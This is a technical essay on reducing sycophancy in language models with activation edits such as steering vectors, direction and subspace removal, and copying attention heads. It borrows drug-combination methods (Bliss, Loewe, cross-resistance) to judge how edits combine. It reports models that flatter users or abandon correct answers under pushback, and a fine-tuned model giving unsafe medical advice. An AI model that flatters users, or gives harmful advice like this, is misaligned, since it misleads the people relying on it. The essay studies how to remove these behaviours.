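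Jain and colleagues checked whether the modes exist without personas. They wrote 80 scenarios with no persona instructions, and a new probe separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each mode had its own kind of scenario, such as a vulnerable friend for harmony or a hostile colleague for conflict avoidance, so the probe may have detected the situation rather than the mode of sycophancy. The probe trained on personas did no better than chance on these scenarios at most layers. Correcting for the overall shift that a persona causes raised its accuracy to 81.7% at layer 22. This suggests some overlap between the two settings, but the researchers made no edits in this check, so it can't show that the modes use separate routes.

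The prompts used in a search can matter as much as the definition of the behaviour. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model gave sycophantic agreement 93% of the time under a casual prompt, 5% under a neutral one and 2% under one that called for an expert. A steering direction derived from the casual prompts represented agreement in general. Steering with it reduced agreement with correct statements about hard facts by 3% under the casual prompt and by 30% under the neutral one. An engineer would have needed casual prompts to find enough sycophancy to trace, and neutral prompts to detect most of the damage to honest agreement.

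## Choosing which edits to combine

A search for routes can find more sites than an engineer can safely edit, because every edit has side effects. Two edits that work well separately can also make a poor pair if they change the same answers. To judge a pair, an engineer needs to predict what the two edits would do together if neither affected the other, then compare that with their measured combined effect.

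### Bliss independence

Suppose edit A stops the sycophantic answer on 60% of the prompts that used to produce one, and edit B stops it on 50%. If B works equally often on the prompts that A fixes and the prompts that A misses, it fixes half of the 40% that A leaves. Together the edits then fix 80%. Pharmacologists call this Bliss independence:

E(A and B) = E(A) + E(B) − E(A) × E(B) = 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8

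The calculation multiplies what remains after each edit. A leaves 40% and B leaves 50%, so together they should leave 20% (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). Ryall and Tan (2015) do the same calculation in *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations* for two drugs that each cut tumour growth to 40% of normal. Together, the drugs should cut it to 16%.

If the combined edit fixes 65% of prompts, B has added only five points to A. If it fixes 95%, the result exceeds the prediction. Each result has more than one possible explanation, and running each edit alone on the same 100 prompts helps distinguish between those explanations.

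| Result of the separate runs | Both edits work | Only A works | Only B works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent successes | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Overlapping successes | 45 | 15 | 5 | 35 |
| Complementary successes | 15 | 45 | 35 | 5 |

If the separate runs look like the bottom row, the edits fix different prompts, which is enough to explain a combined result of 95%. If they look like the top row and the combination still fixes 95, at least 15 of those are answers that neither edit could fix alone, a result that redundant routes would produce.

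We would expect a combined result of 65% from the middle row. With the top row, the same result would mean that combining the edits had undone at least 15 successes, so the edits interfere with each other. Small differences aren't worth explaining, because at a true success rate of 80%, the number of successes in a sample of 100 prompts typically varies by about four.

### Loewe additivity

Bliss independence gives odd results when both treatments are the same drug. For example, if a drug follows the Hill equation with an EC50 of 4, a maximum effect of 100% and a Hill coefficient (n) of 4, a dose of 4 works in 50% of cases, so Bliss predicts 75% for two such doses. But a dose of 8 works in 94%, so the drug seems to reinforce itself. With n = 1, Bliss still predicts 75%, but a dose of 8 works in only 67%, so the drug seems to interfere with itself.

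Loewe additivity avoids this problem by comparing doses instead of effects:

a/A + b/B = 1

Here *A* and *B* are the doses at which each drug alone produces some chosen effect, and *a* and *b* are the doses that produce it together. The left-hand side is the combination index, which is below 1 for synergy and above 1 for antagonism. A drug combined with itself always has an index of 1, because two half-doses make a full dose. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* defines additive drugs by this half-dose rule.

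For example, suppose one steering vector halves sycophancy at a dose of 8 and another does so at a dose of 20. Under Loewe additivity, doses of 4 and 10 together should also halve it. If doses of 2 and 5 together are enough, the index is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The method only works if each edit can reach the chosen effect alone.

Adding the same vector at two layers probably acts more like one stronger edit than like two different edits. Most of a vector added at layer 20 is usually still in the residual stream at layer 22, so adding it again there gives later layers roughly what they would have received from twice the vector at layer 20. The fair baseline is therefore the doubled vector at layer 20 alone. If that works as well as the two-layer edit and does no more damage, the second site has only made the edit stronger.

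Ryall and Tan suggest that drugs acting on the same linear pathway may follow Loewe additivity, and those acting on parallel pathways may follow Bliss independence. They say it is unclear which model performs better when the mechanism is uncertain. The mechanism is usually uncertain in a language model, so an apparent synergy is more credible if the pair of edits has a larger effect than both models predict.

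### Logits and probabilities can give different verdicts

Suppose each of two edits alone lowers the logit difference between the sycophantic answer and the other answer by 2, and together they lower it by 4, so their effects add exactly on the logit scale. The table shows the same results as probabilities of a sycophantic answer.

| Starting logit difference | No edit | One edit | Both edits | Bliss prediction for both |
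|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 27% | 56% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 5% | 10% |

The edits work the same way in both rows. When the difference starts at 3, each edit removes 22 percentage points and the pair removes 68, so they seem to reinforce each other strongly. When it starts at 1, each edit removes 46 points and the pair again removes 68, which is less than the sum but still more than the Bliss prediction.

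*Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026) notes that Bliss independence amounts to adding effects on the log scale of the fraction that remains. For a rare behaviour, this scale is nearly the same as the logit scale. From a starting logit difference of −3, the probability falls from 4.7% to 0.7% with one edit and to 0.09% with both, which matches the Bliss prediction.

Logits are more useful for working out how two edits interact, while the rate of bad answers matters more for deciding whether to deploy them. An engineer should choose the scale before running the test, because it's easy to find one afterwards on which the pair looks synergistic.

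### What an interaction reveals about the circuit

In the two tiny networks described earlier, removing both parallel components had a larger effect than the separate removals added together, and removing both components in series had a smaller one. GPT-2 small follows the parallel pattern on the name task. In Gong and colleagues' test, the combined removal caused a loss of 1.30 logits, while the losses from the separate removals summed to 0.67. Erramilli found the same pattern with different prompts in *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026). Removing the name movers lowered the right name's margin by 0.463 and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350, but removing both lowered it by 1.869.

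Components that work against a behaviour can also produce a large interaction. Erramilli removed the name movers and the two negative name movers, first separately and then together, and averaged the results over eight prompt formats. Removing the negative name movers, which push against the right name, raised the margin by 2.270, and removing the name movers lowered it by 0.304. These effects add up to a rise of 1.966, but removing both groups raised the margin by only 0.136. The gap of 1.830 is bigger than the gap for the backups, which was about 1.08. Yet the combination is useless for removing the behaviour, because it leaves the model slightly better at the task.

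The earlier example of a backup and a counterweight shows the same problem. In each case, the effect of removing two components together exceeded the sum of their separate effects by 0.7, but the combined removal lowered the behaviour by 1.0 with the backup and only 0.3 with the counterweight. It's therefore better to choose a pair by its combined effect than by its interaction score.

The terminology is confusing too. Researchers who restore components call parallel routes redundant, while researchers who remove components may call the same routes synergistic.

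Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed related features from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Removing two features together had about 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had 59%. Only seven of 5,000 downstream effects exceeded the sum. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, but if the features were interchangeable backups, removing them together would have had more than the summed effect. Features that feed the same later step, or a measure that saturates, would explain the result better. Geneformer isn't a language model, but the result is a reason not to combine edits just because their sites look related.

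Testing every pair can still miss an interaction among three components. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, proved this for a network that outputs whether an odd number of its three inputs are on. Any two inputs are useless for predicting the output without the third. Some standard interaction scores are zero for every pair, and others spread the three-way effect over the pairs, which makes it look like several two-way effects. An engineer who plans to deploy three edits therefore needs to test all three together.

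### Why R-CHOP works without synergy

Some of the most successful drug combinations have no synergy, although drug developers often look for it. R-CHOP is a five-drug treatment that often cures diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. *A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing* (Palmer, Chidley and Sorger, 2019) tested all ten pairs of its drugs on lymphoma cells, at 11 doses of each drug. No pair was synergistic by either the Bliss or the Loewe standard.

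Some drugs interfered with each other. Vincristine kills dividing cells, and it killed far fewer alongside either of two DNA-damaging drugs, probably because the damage stopped cells from dividing. With all five drugs together, the combination index was 0.80, 1.1 and 1.7 in three cell lines. Researchers commonly call a combination synergistic only if the index is below 0.5.

Palmer and colleagues then tested an older idea, that the drugs work well together because different cells resist different drugs. They mutated a million lymphoma cells, gave each a DNA barcode, let them multiply, and treated separate cultures with one drug each. Between 2,000 and 13,000 barcoded clones resisted each of the four drugs that killed cells in culture. Only 30 to 300 resisted both drugs in any pair, and none resisted all four.

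Some clones will resist two drugs by chance, so the researchers measured cross-resistance on a scale from 0 to 1:

cross-resistance = (observed overlap − overlap expected by chance) / (largest possible overlap − overlap expected by chance)

The average for R-CHOP was 0.016, compared with 0.69 for vincristine tested against itself at different concentrations. Even identical treatments don't reach 1 in practice, because which cells survive is partly random.

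Low cross-resistance matters because it lets a second drug kill most of the cells that survive the first. A drug dose tends to kill a fixed fraction of cancer cells, however many there are. Oncologists call each tenfold reduction one log-kill, so a drug that kills 99% of cells achieves two. If a second drug also kills 99%, and surviving the first doesn't change a cell's chance of surviving the second, then the combination kills 99.99% of cells, or four log-kills.

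| Survivors of the first drug that also survive the second | Cells left from 10 billion | Total killed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (chance overlap) | 1 million | 99.99% |
| 10% | 10 million | 99.9% |
| 100% (both drugs miss the same cells) | 100 million | 99% |

If both drugs miss the same 1%, the second adds nothing. Even a 10% overlap among the survivors wastes half of its log-kills.

Low cross-resistance isn't enough, however. A patient can have more than 10 billion lymphoma cells at diagnosis, so Palmer and colleagues estimate that the five drugs have to contribute an average of two or three log-kills each. Their experiments used cultured cells, which leave out most of the immune system. One of the drugs, prednisone, kills lymphoma cells in patients but only slowed their growth in culture. The results are strong evidence that R-CHOP doesn't need synergy between its drugs, but they can't rule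 out interactions that occur only in the body.

### Independent action and the rarity of synergy

A combination of drugs can even help a group of patients when no individual benefits from more than one of them. Palmer and Sorger (2017) call this independent action in *Combination Cancer Therapy Can Confer Benefit via Patient-to-Patient Variability*. Each patient responds as well as they would have to the better of the two drugs alone, and the combination helps because doctors can't tell in advance which drug that is.

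Palmer and Sorger's main example is a melanoma trial of ipilimumab and nivolumab. The median time before the cancer progressed or the patient died was 3.0 months on ipilimumab, 7.1 on nivolumab and 12.9 on both. They simulated patients by drawing a response to each drug from the trial data and keeping the better one. The predicted median was 14.3 months if the responses were unrelated and 12.7 if their correlation was 0.25. If the responses had been perfectly correlated, adding ipilimumab would have had no benefit. The prediction at 0.25 is close to the trial result partly because they couldn't measure the correlation in these patients and chose a value that fitted.

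Experiments on human tumours grown in mice avoid this problem, because researchers can give the same tumour different drugs in different animals. In one such dataset, the average correlation was 0.37 across all drugs, 0.51 for drugs with related targets, and 0.28 between targeted drugs and chemotherapy. With both chosen in hindsight, each tumour's best single drug worked about as well as its best combination. Exceptions included a pair of drugs that held back melanomas about five times longer than independent action predicted.

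A Bliss calculation can be badly wrong for a particular combination. *Developing combination strategies using PD-1 checkpoint inhibitors to treat cancer* (Schmidt, 2018) lists response rates for several drug combinations, although the published predictions mostly add the two single-drug rates. Applying the full Bliss formula to Schmidt's figures gives a predicted response rate of 39% for pembrolizumab with axitinib in kidney cancer, but 73% of patients responded. For nivolumab with gemcitabine and cisplatin in lung cancer, it gives 46%, but 33% responded. Some of the error probably comes from comparing trials with different patients.

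In *A pan-cancer screen identifies drug combination benefit in cancer cell lines*, Vis, Jaaks and colleagues (2024) looked for synergy on a much larger scale, testing 51 drug pairs in 757 cell lines. They counted a result as synergistic if the pair was at least eight times as potent as Bliss predicted, or left at least 20% fewer living cells. About 12% of results met this standard. Another 31% were close to the Bliss prediction, and 54% were about as good as the better drug alone.

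Synergistic results were more likely than the others to be strong, so synergy is still worth having. But many strong results came from the other groups, and a score that counted any strong benefit predicted responses in mice better than synergy did. Vis and colleagues tested one drug in each pair at two doses and kept the more favourable classification, so their figures probably overstate how often a combination helps at a fixed dose.

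### Finding edits that fail on different prompts

An engineer choosing which edits to combine can look for ones that work well alone and fail on different prompts. Suppose a model is given a million prompts that would normally make it sycophantic, and each of two edits prevents this on 99% of them. Either edit alone leaves 10,000 sycophantic answers. Together they leave about 100 if their failures are independent, but may still leave 10,000 if they fail on the same prompts.

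The cross-resistance formula also works for edits. Suppose two edits each fail on 100 of 1,000 test prompts. Both would fail on about ten of the same prompts by chance, and on 100 at most. If they both fail on 55, the cross-resistance is (55 − 10)/(100 − 10) = 0.5. The engineer can find out how high the score can go in practice by sampling one edit's answers twice and comparing the edit with itself, as Palmer and colleagues did with vincristine.

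Two steering vectors that point in different directions may still act through the same circuits. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that refusal vectors from different training methods, applied at the same layer, acted through circuits with about 90% overlap, even though the vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. If the same is true of sycophancy, an engineer who combines two such vectors may be making much the same edit twice. Shared circuits are a reason to suspect that two edits will fail on the same cases, but only a comparison of their failures can measure how often they do.

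Two edits that are each too weak to change an answer may change it together. Shared failures are therefore weaker evidence against a combination in a model than in a tumour. If both edits lower the logit differences on the shared failures, combining the edits may work, but so may strengthening one of them. If neither edit changes the logit differences, those prompts probably need an edit at another site.

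If edits show independent action, so that each prompt needs only one of them, an engineer could train a classifier to choose an edit for each prompt instead of combining them. Each answer would then carry the side effects of only one edit. This requires predicting which edit will work, and doctors give both drugs because they have the same problem with patients. An engineer can at least rerun the same prompt with each edit to collect training data.

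### Predicting untried combinations

With 20 candidate edits there are 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, so an engineer can only test a few. Erramilli's approach is to change several components at once, measure the result, and fit a formula:

effect = x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + (a term for each interacting pair, such as g₁₂a₁a₂)

Here *a₁* is the strength of the first edit, *x₁* is its separate effect, and *g₁₂* is the interaction between the first two edits. The engineer starts without the pair terms, predicts the effects of combinations left out of the fit, and adds pair terms only if the prediction errors are too large.

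Erramilli tried this on 239 combinations of the 13 name movers, backups and negative name movers in GPT-2 small. The simplest version counted how many heads of each kind were missing and gave each count its own dose-response curve.

| Formula | Variance explained in untried combinations |
|---|---|
| No interactions | 75.2% |
| Plus name movers × backups | 77.4% |
| Plus name movers × negative name movers | 88.7% |
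| Plus all three pairs of groups | 90.7% |

One interaction term removed more than half of the remaining error. The term for the backups helped little, even though removing both whole groups had shown a strong interaction. That interaction is largest when most of both groups are missing, and few of the tested combinations removed that much. An engineer who intends to remove whole groups should therefore include whole-group removals in the measurements, because a formula that is accurate on average may fail in that case. A three-way interaction of about 0.32 logits also remained after Erramilli accounted for pairwise interactions.

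For edits at eight layers of Qwen 2.5 7B, a formula without interactions between edits explained 98.3% of the variance in a measure of refusal, and adding a term for every pair of edits did not detectably improve it. So interactions can matter a lot in a small model and hardly at all in a larger one, depending on the edits and the behaviour.

The number of measurements can be manageable if few interactions matter. In an artificial system with 64 components and 2,016 possible pairs, Erramilli recovered the right pairs from 64 to 72 measurements. But this system had only four real effects, two of them interactions, and the formula included the right terms by design. The GPT-2 small test also relied on groups of heads that earlier researchers had identified, and its predictions covered a single prompt template. For a trait such as sycophancy, these formulas are a good way to choose what to test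 next but can't replace testing.

### One strong edit or many weak ones

An engineer could weaken several components instead of removing one completely. Agoston, Csermely and Pongor made a general case for this in 2005 in *Multiple, weak hits confuse complex systems*, using a gene-regulation network as their example. Whether it would help in a language model depends on how the routes connect.

The table below uses the earlier parallel network, with two routes of strength 0.8 and a cap of 1. In the series network, a signal of 1 passes through A and then B, and weakening either component by some fraction reduces the signal by that fraction.

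| Edit | Behaviour left, parallel | Behaviour left, series |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A completely | 0.80 | 0 |
| Halve both A and B | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Cut both A and B by three quarters | 0.40 | 0.06 |

In the parallel network, halving both routes does as much as removing one, and cutting both by three quarters does far more than any edit to A alone could. In the series network, one complete removal does more than partial cuts to both. The series result for halving both matches the Bliss prediction exactly (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), so a pair that fits it doesn't have to act on separate routes.

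Several weak edits may also do less damage than one strong edit. If damage rises with the square of the dose, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory predicts for small doses, splitting one dose equally across four sites causes a sixteenth of the damage at each site and a quarter in total. This holds only if the four disturbances are unrelated. If they all push later layers in the same direction, as adding the same vector at four layers would, they add up to the original disturbance and do as much damage as the single edit.

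Splitting one strong edit into several weak ones may also lose the intended effect. If the behaviour follows an S-curve, four edits at quarter strength can each fall on the flat part and do almost nothing alone, so the engineer won't know whether they work until all four are on. Weakening components doesn't avoid compensation, because the backups in GPT-2 small responded even when the name movers were only halved. Nobody seems to have directly compared one strong edit with many weak ones on a trait like sycophancy, so the case for many weak edits still rests mostly on arithmetic. *First-Order Steering* (2026) reports that steering at every layer beats steering at one layer in some models but not in others.

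### Combined side effects

R-CHOP's drugs have mostly different dose-limiting side effects, so doctors can give each one at close to its full dose. Palmer and colleagues contrast it with a seven-drug regimen that failed to improve survival over CHOP, the four-drug version without rituximab. They suggest that some of the seven drugs may not have worked in many patients, and that overlapping side effects may have forced doctors to reduce or interrupt doses. Ipilimumab and nivolumab also share side effects, such as rashes and inflammation of the bowel. Schmidt reports that combining drugs of these two types makes such side effects more common, and that some become life-threatening.

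Edits to language models probably often overlap in this way, because the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured were mostly changes in how terse or elaborate answers were. Two edits that each make answers slightly more elaborate could be acceptable alone but make answers too elaborate when combined. It might be better to combine one of them with an edit that makes answers terser, provided that the intended effects don't cancel along with the side effects.

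The evidence on where to put two steering vectors is mixed. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that vectors for different attributes, such as the language of an answer and its conciseness, could work together when each was applied at its own best layer. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, which may be why they didn't interfere. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that every method of combining two vectors reduced the expression of the traits by at least 15%, and one trait often dominated the other.

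In the second study, placing the vectors at different layers could make the text incoherent, possibly because each vector then acted at full strength. Scaling both to the same length and adding them at one layer kept the text more coherent but left the traits unbalanced. The two studies' results don't necessarily conflict, because they used different traits and doses. But they mean an engineer can't assume that two edits will stay within the usable range when combined at the doses that worked best separately.

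A pair of edits also has to outperform the better of the two applied alone at a higher strength. If that single edit reduces the behaviour by the same amount with less damage, the second site isn't worth using, even if the two edits appear synergistic.

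## Removing a behaviour while the model runs

An engineer who can't retrain a model can still change its activations each time it runs, for example by removing a direction from them. Unlike steering, this edit can't be made stronger once the activations have no component along that direction. The engineer can then only remove more directions, edit more layers, or replace the outputs of whole components.

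| Edit | What it can block | Main cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction at one layer | One linear copy of the signal | Usually small | Later layers rebuild the signal |
| The same direction at every layer | Every component that writes the signal along that direction | Layers that use the direction for something else lose it too | The behaviour falls only partly, and a new probe finds the signal in another direction |
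| A subspace at one layer | Several linear copies in that layer | A random subspace of the same size may also do damage | Later layers rebuild the signal, or use a nonlinear copy |
| A subspace at every layer | Linear copies that lie in different directions at different layers | The most fitting work and the most risk to other abilities | Related abilities disappear along with the behaviour |
| Outputs of selected heads | Those heads, whichever directions they write to | A long search, and sometimes a second model running alongside | A component outside the set takes over |

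### From one layer to every layer

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example of rebuilding in Ouro, a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Removing the direction for one concept during the second loop changed none of 42 answers, because later loops restored the missing content. Removing ten directions during that loop left only 6 of the 42 answers unchanged. Those ten directions best reconstructed the whole activation, so some of the larger effect may be general damage.

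The usual remedy is to remove the same direction at every layer. Jalal-Kamali did this to reduce Llama's clarifying questions, using a direction estimated at layer 40. Across the two halves of the data, Llama stopped asking a clarifying question on 32 requests and started asking one on only 2.

Removing a random direction barely changed the number of clarifying questions, but it changed the wording of 42 of the 50 answers in one half and 44 in the other. This makes it a better control than one that leaves the text unchanged, because it shows that the model can be disturbed at every layer and still ask about as many clarifying questions.

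All-layer removal blocks any component that writes along the chosen direction, including backup heads the engineer hasn't identified. It doesn't block components that write the same signal along a different direction. The direction that carries a signal may also differ between layer 40 and layer 70, which could explain some of the clarifying questions that survived.

The same edit had a smaller effect on one form of sycophancy. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked models trivia questions, objected to their correct answers, and counted how often the models switched to a wrong one. In three of the models, they then removed the direction that best separated switching from keeping the correct answer. The AUC column shows how well that direction separated the two on questions not used to fit it.

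| Model | AUC | Change in switching, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.78 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.63 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

Qwen 7B's switching rate fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, so almost three quarters of the switches remained. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's AUC predicts whether removing it will have an effect. That is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it, and the interval for the smallest model includes a fall as large as Qwen 7B's. Their control was the weak direction in the 1.5B model. A random direction in Qwen 7B would have been a more direct comparison.

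Effects of this size are also easy to create or hide by accident. When Aamir and Bin Adil ran one model with 16-bit arithmetic instead of 32-bit, about one label in ten changed. An engineer should therefore run the edited and unedited models at the same precision and with the same software.

### Erasing a subspace, and erasing it at every layer

Whether one direction is enough depends partly on how the engineer chooses it. In the earlier example of a layer that holds h = (y, y), removing a probe's direction left a second copy intact. But the average activation is (1, 1) when y is 1 and (0, 0) when y is 0. The difference between these averages is (1, 1), and removing that direction clears both copies.

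Removing the difference between two groups' average activations makes the averages equal, so a logistic regression probe trained on the same examples can no longer distinguish the groups. However, an average estimated from a few dozen examples is never exact, and the averages become equal only at the layer where the engineer measured them. Information about the group can also survive in nonlinear form.

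*LEACE* (2023) introduced a way to calculate such an erasure directly while changing the activations as little as possible. It also introduced concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer. Earlier researchers had used iterative nullspace projection for this kind of test, but its limitations restricted them to a single layer.

In concept scrubbing, the engineer fits the first layer's erasure and switches it on before fitting the next layer's. The order matters because each erasure changes the activations that later layers receive. Suppose the intact model's activation is (y, 0) at one layer, and the next layer adds (0, y) to make (y, y). An engineer who fits both erasures to the intact model will remove the direction (1, 0) at the first layer and (1, 1) at the second.

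With the first erasure on, the first layer holds (0, 0). If the second layer can still recover *y* from a nonlinear trace, it adds (0, y) as before. The second erasure then removes the (1, 1) direction, which leaves (−y/2, y/2), and a probe can still read *y* perfectly from that. If the engineer had fitted the second erasure with the first already on, it would have removed the (0, 1) direction and left (0, 0).

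Erasing a concept at every layer can do a lot of damage, depending on the method. Models predicted text better when part-of-speech information was removed from the input to every layer with LEACE than with an older method called SAL. In one model, perplexity was 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL.

*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) gives a good template for checking whether an erasure was complete and selective. The researchers scrubbed information about syntax from models trained for tasks such as translation, then trained a new linear probe to see whether any was left. To test whether the erasure was selective, they also measured accuracy on word-to-word translation, which doesn't need syntax, and found that it fell only slightly.

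Removing several subspaces can leave much of an effect intact. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) made steering vectors for risk-taking by several methods, using sources such as descriptions of risk-takers, broad personality profiles and a model's own choices in a card game. They then measured how much of each vector's effect remained when they removed the directions found by other methods.

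They first removed those directions only from the steering vector itself. For vectors based on descriptions of risk-takers, removing one other family of directions at a time left an average of 72% of the effect on questionnaire answers, while removing all the others together left 7%. For personality profiles, the figures were 76% and 33%. The families therefore overlapped, which removing one at a time mostly failed to show. Removing a circuit's backups one at a time can miss its redundancy in a similar way.

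Next, they removed the directions from the model's activations at every layer and token. Between 32% and 61% of the steering effects survived, depending on the kind of vector and on whether they measured questionnaire answers or choices. The surviving part must have reached the output through activity outside the removed subspaces. The researchers had added the steering vectors themselves, so these percentages don't measure how much of a natural behaviour would survive.

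In another of their tests, removing 12 directions for surface features, such as quantities and response format, eliminated the steering effect on questionnaire answers, while removing a random subspace of the same size left 99% of it. But removing the 12 directions also shifted the unsteered model's answers, so the edit may simply have disrupted its ability to answer questionnaires. A random control can't rule this out, because random directions rarely affect the computation that produces an answer. The engineer also needs to test the edit on ordinary questions in the same format.

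### Replacing the outputs of selected heads

Editing a set of heads doesn't require the signal to lie along any particular direction, but the engineer needs values to replace each head's output. If the behaviour came from fine-tuning, the engineer can get realistic values by running both models on the same text and copying the chosen heads' outputs from the original model into the fine-tuned one.

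An exploratory test applied this to a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that gave bad medical advice after fine-tuning. The search tested components one at a time, then built up a set, keeping each addition only if the advice improved and accuracy on science questions held up. The final set had 17 heads. A language model then judged replies to 36 new questions without being told which edit had produced each one.

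| Model | Safe answers out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 30 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 |
| Fine-tuned, one direction removed | 10 |
| Fine-tuned, 17 heads copied from the original | 27 |

The same approach raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30 in a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The original model gave 24. Each result comes from one run on a small sample, but the gap between 10 and 27 is large. That gap is consistent with a behaviour that depends on many small contributions, which a set of heads can cover better than one direction can.

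Copying heads from one model to another requires keeping both in memory and roughly doubles the computation. It also depends on the two models representing information in nearly the same way, which is more likely after the light fine-tuning used here than after a full retraining. For a trait such as sycophancy, there is often no version of the model without the trait to copy from. When 12 components found by the same kind of search were switched off instead, the rate of sycophantic choices fell only from 97% to 78%.

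The sycophancy search also showed why one ability test isn't enough. Three first-layer heads scored highest of all the components and passed the science test, but switching them off lowered the model's agreeableness from 99% to between 51% and 82%. An engineer should therefore track other traits during the search as well as after it.

### What a null result can show

If removing a direction changes nothing, the model may not need it, or the experiment may have failed to detect an effect. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a direction in each of 25 models that separates descriptions of pain from other content, including other unpleasant content. Adding it made all the models write distressed text, but in 24 of the models, removing it had no visible effect on replies to 100 hostile conversations.

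Tagliabue and colleagues' most reliable single-direction edit changed the weights so that no component could write along the direction, which reduced the activations' projection onto it to zero at every layer. The versions that edited activations during the run didn't reach zero, and one lowered the projection by only about 40%, so the researchers put less trust in the null results from those versions.

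Even the complete removal gives little evidence about whether the models use the direction, because they showed no distress before the edit and so had none to reduce. They mostly agreed with the user or said that AI has no human feelings. A zero projection also doesn't rule out copies of the signal in other directions, which a new probe might detect.

The exception was Gemma 2 2B, which began to treat some of the hostility as a joke. It did this in none of the 100 conversations before the edit, or after the researchers removed a random direction, a fear direction or a negative-emotion direction. It did so in 6 after they removed one version of the pain direction, 17 after they removed another, and 26 after they removed both. Counting only expressions of distress would have missed this change, which is a reason to read the answers before reporting that an edit did nothing.

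A null result is also weak evidence unless the edit removed the signal. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tried to remove information about truth at two layers. At layer 24, new probes still scored 0.91 to 1.00. At layer 32, removing two, four or eight directions lowered the score to about 0.60. A control with shuffled labels scored about 0.58 instead of the expected 0.50, so an engineer should measure chance performance rather than assume it. Because the removal hadn't reliably worked, the paper drew no conclusion about whether the model used the information.

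Sometimes removing a direction has little effect because the direction carries little. When Jiang removed a probe's direction from a pretrained Mamba model, which isn't a transformer, accuracy on the parity task fell by only 0.02%. The activations varied no more along that direction than along a random one, so there was little to remove. Deleting 256 probe directions reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 89%, while deleting 256 random ones reduced it by about 1%.

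A large drop in accuracy can also be misleading. On Jiang's bracket-counting task, removing one direction reduced a small transformer's accuracy by almost a third, yet a new probe could still read the bracket depth perfectly. The model was sensitive to losing that direction, but the experiment couldn't show how it would perform without the depth information.

A null result is useful only if the behaviour was common before the removal, new probes perform at chance after it, and the confidence interval excludes any effect large enough to matter. The result then suggests that the behaviour doesn't depend on the linear copies at those sites for those prompts, though it may still depend on other sites or nonlinear copies.

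### Two depths of one pathway, or two pathways

In the growth pathway described earlier, BRAF activates MEK, which activates ERK. Doctors often treat BRAF-mutant melanoma with both a BRAF inhibitor and a MEK inhibitor, which block the same chain at two points. Melanomas that resist a BRAF inhibitor often reactivate the chain below BRAF, for example through the related protein CRAF. That signal still has to pass through MEK, so the MEK inhibitor can block it. The combination controls the cancer for longer than a BRAF inhibitor alone, but many tumours eventually resist it too. It works much less well in colorectal cancer, where the useful second drug blocks EGFR instead.

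Removing one direction at every layer blocks one form of the signal repeatedly, so it still works if a later component writes the signal back after the first cut. It can also stop several redundant heads at once if they all write along that direction, but a head that writes along another direction needs a separate edit. The method is closer to combining BRAF and MEK inhibitors than to combining BRAF and EGFR inhibitors, because a MEK inhibitor stops signals that reach MEK from different proteins but not growth signals that bypass it.

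The comparison is weaker for side effects. BRAF inhibitors can activate the growth pathway in healthy cells and cause skin tumours, and adding a MEK inhibitor makes these tumours less common. There is no reason to expect a similar benefit from removing a direction at more layers, which usually just makes the edit more likely to disturb the model's other abilities.

### Choosing an edit

These experiments suggest an order in which to try the edits, though it is an inference from separate studies and not a tested protocol.

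1. Measure how often the unedited model shows the behaviour on held-out prompts. If it almost never does, find prompts that produce it before removing anything.
2. Remove the difference between the average activations with and without the behaviour, at one layer. Do the same with several random directions. If the behaviour falls far enough and the random directions leave it alone, stop there.
3. If too much of the behaviour remains, train new probes at the edited layer and at several later ones, with the edit switched on. Use shuffled labels to find their chance level.
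4. If a new probe can read the signal at the edited layer, erase more directions there, and compare the damage with that from a random subspace of the same size.
5. If the signal is gone at the edited layer but returns later, check whether it returns along the original direction. If it does, remove that direction at the later layers as well. If it returns along others, fit a separate erasure at each layer, in order from first to last.
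6. If probes find nothing but the behaviour continues, look for components instead of directions. Copy head outputs from a version of the model without the behaviour if one exists. Otherwise, use conditional co-ablation to look for backups, starting from components already known to matter.
7. After each step, test ordinary questions in the same format, general ability and other traits. If a broader edit costs more in these tests than it gains on the target behaviour, go back to the narrower one.

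## Adding a behaviour and keeping it through a long answer

Redundancy makes a behaviour hard to remove but should make it easy to add, because one working route may be enough. In the earlier network where A and B each had a strength of 0.8, switching on A alone produces most of the behaviour, although switching off A alone reduces it only slightly.

Pharmacology has a similar asymmetry. An agonist is a drug that activates a receptor, and an antagonist is a drug that blocks one. Some tissues have more receptors than a full response requires, so a strong agonist can produce that response by activating only some of them. An antagonist may have to block most of them before the response falls much.

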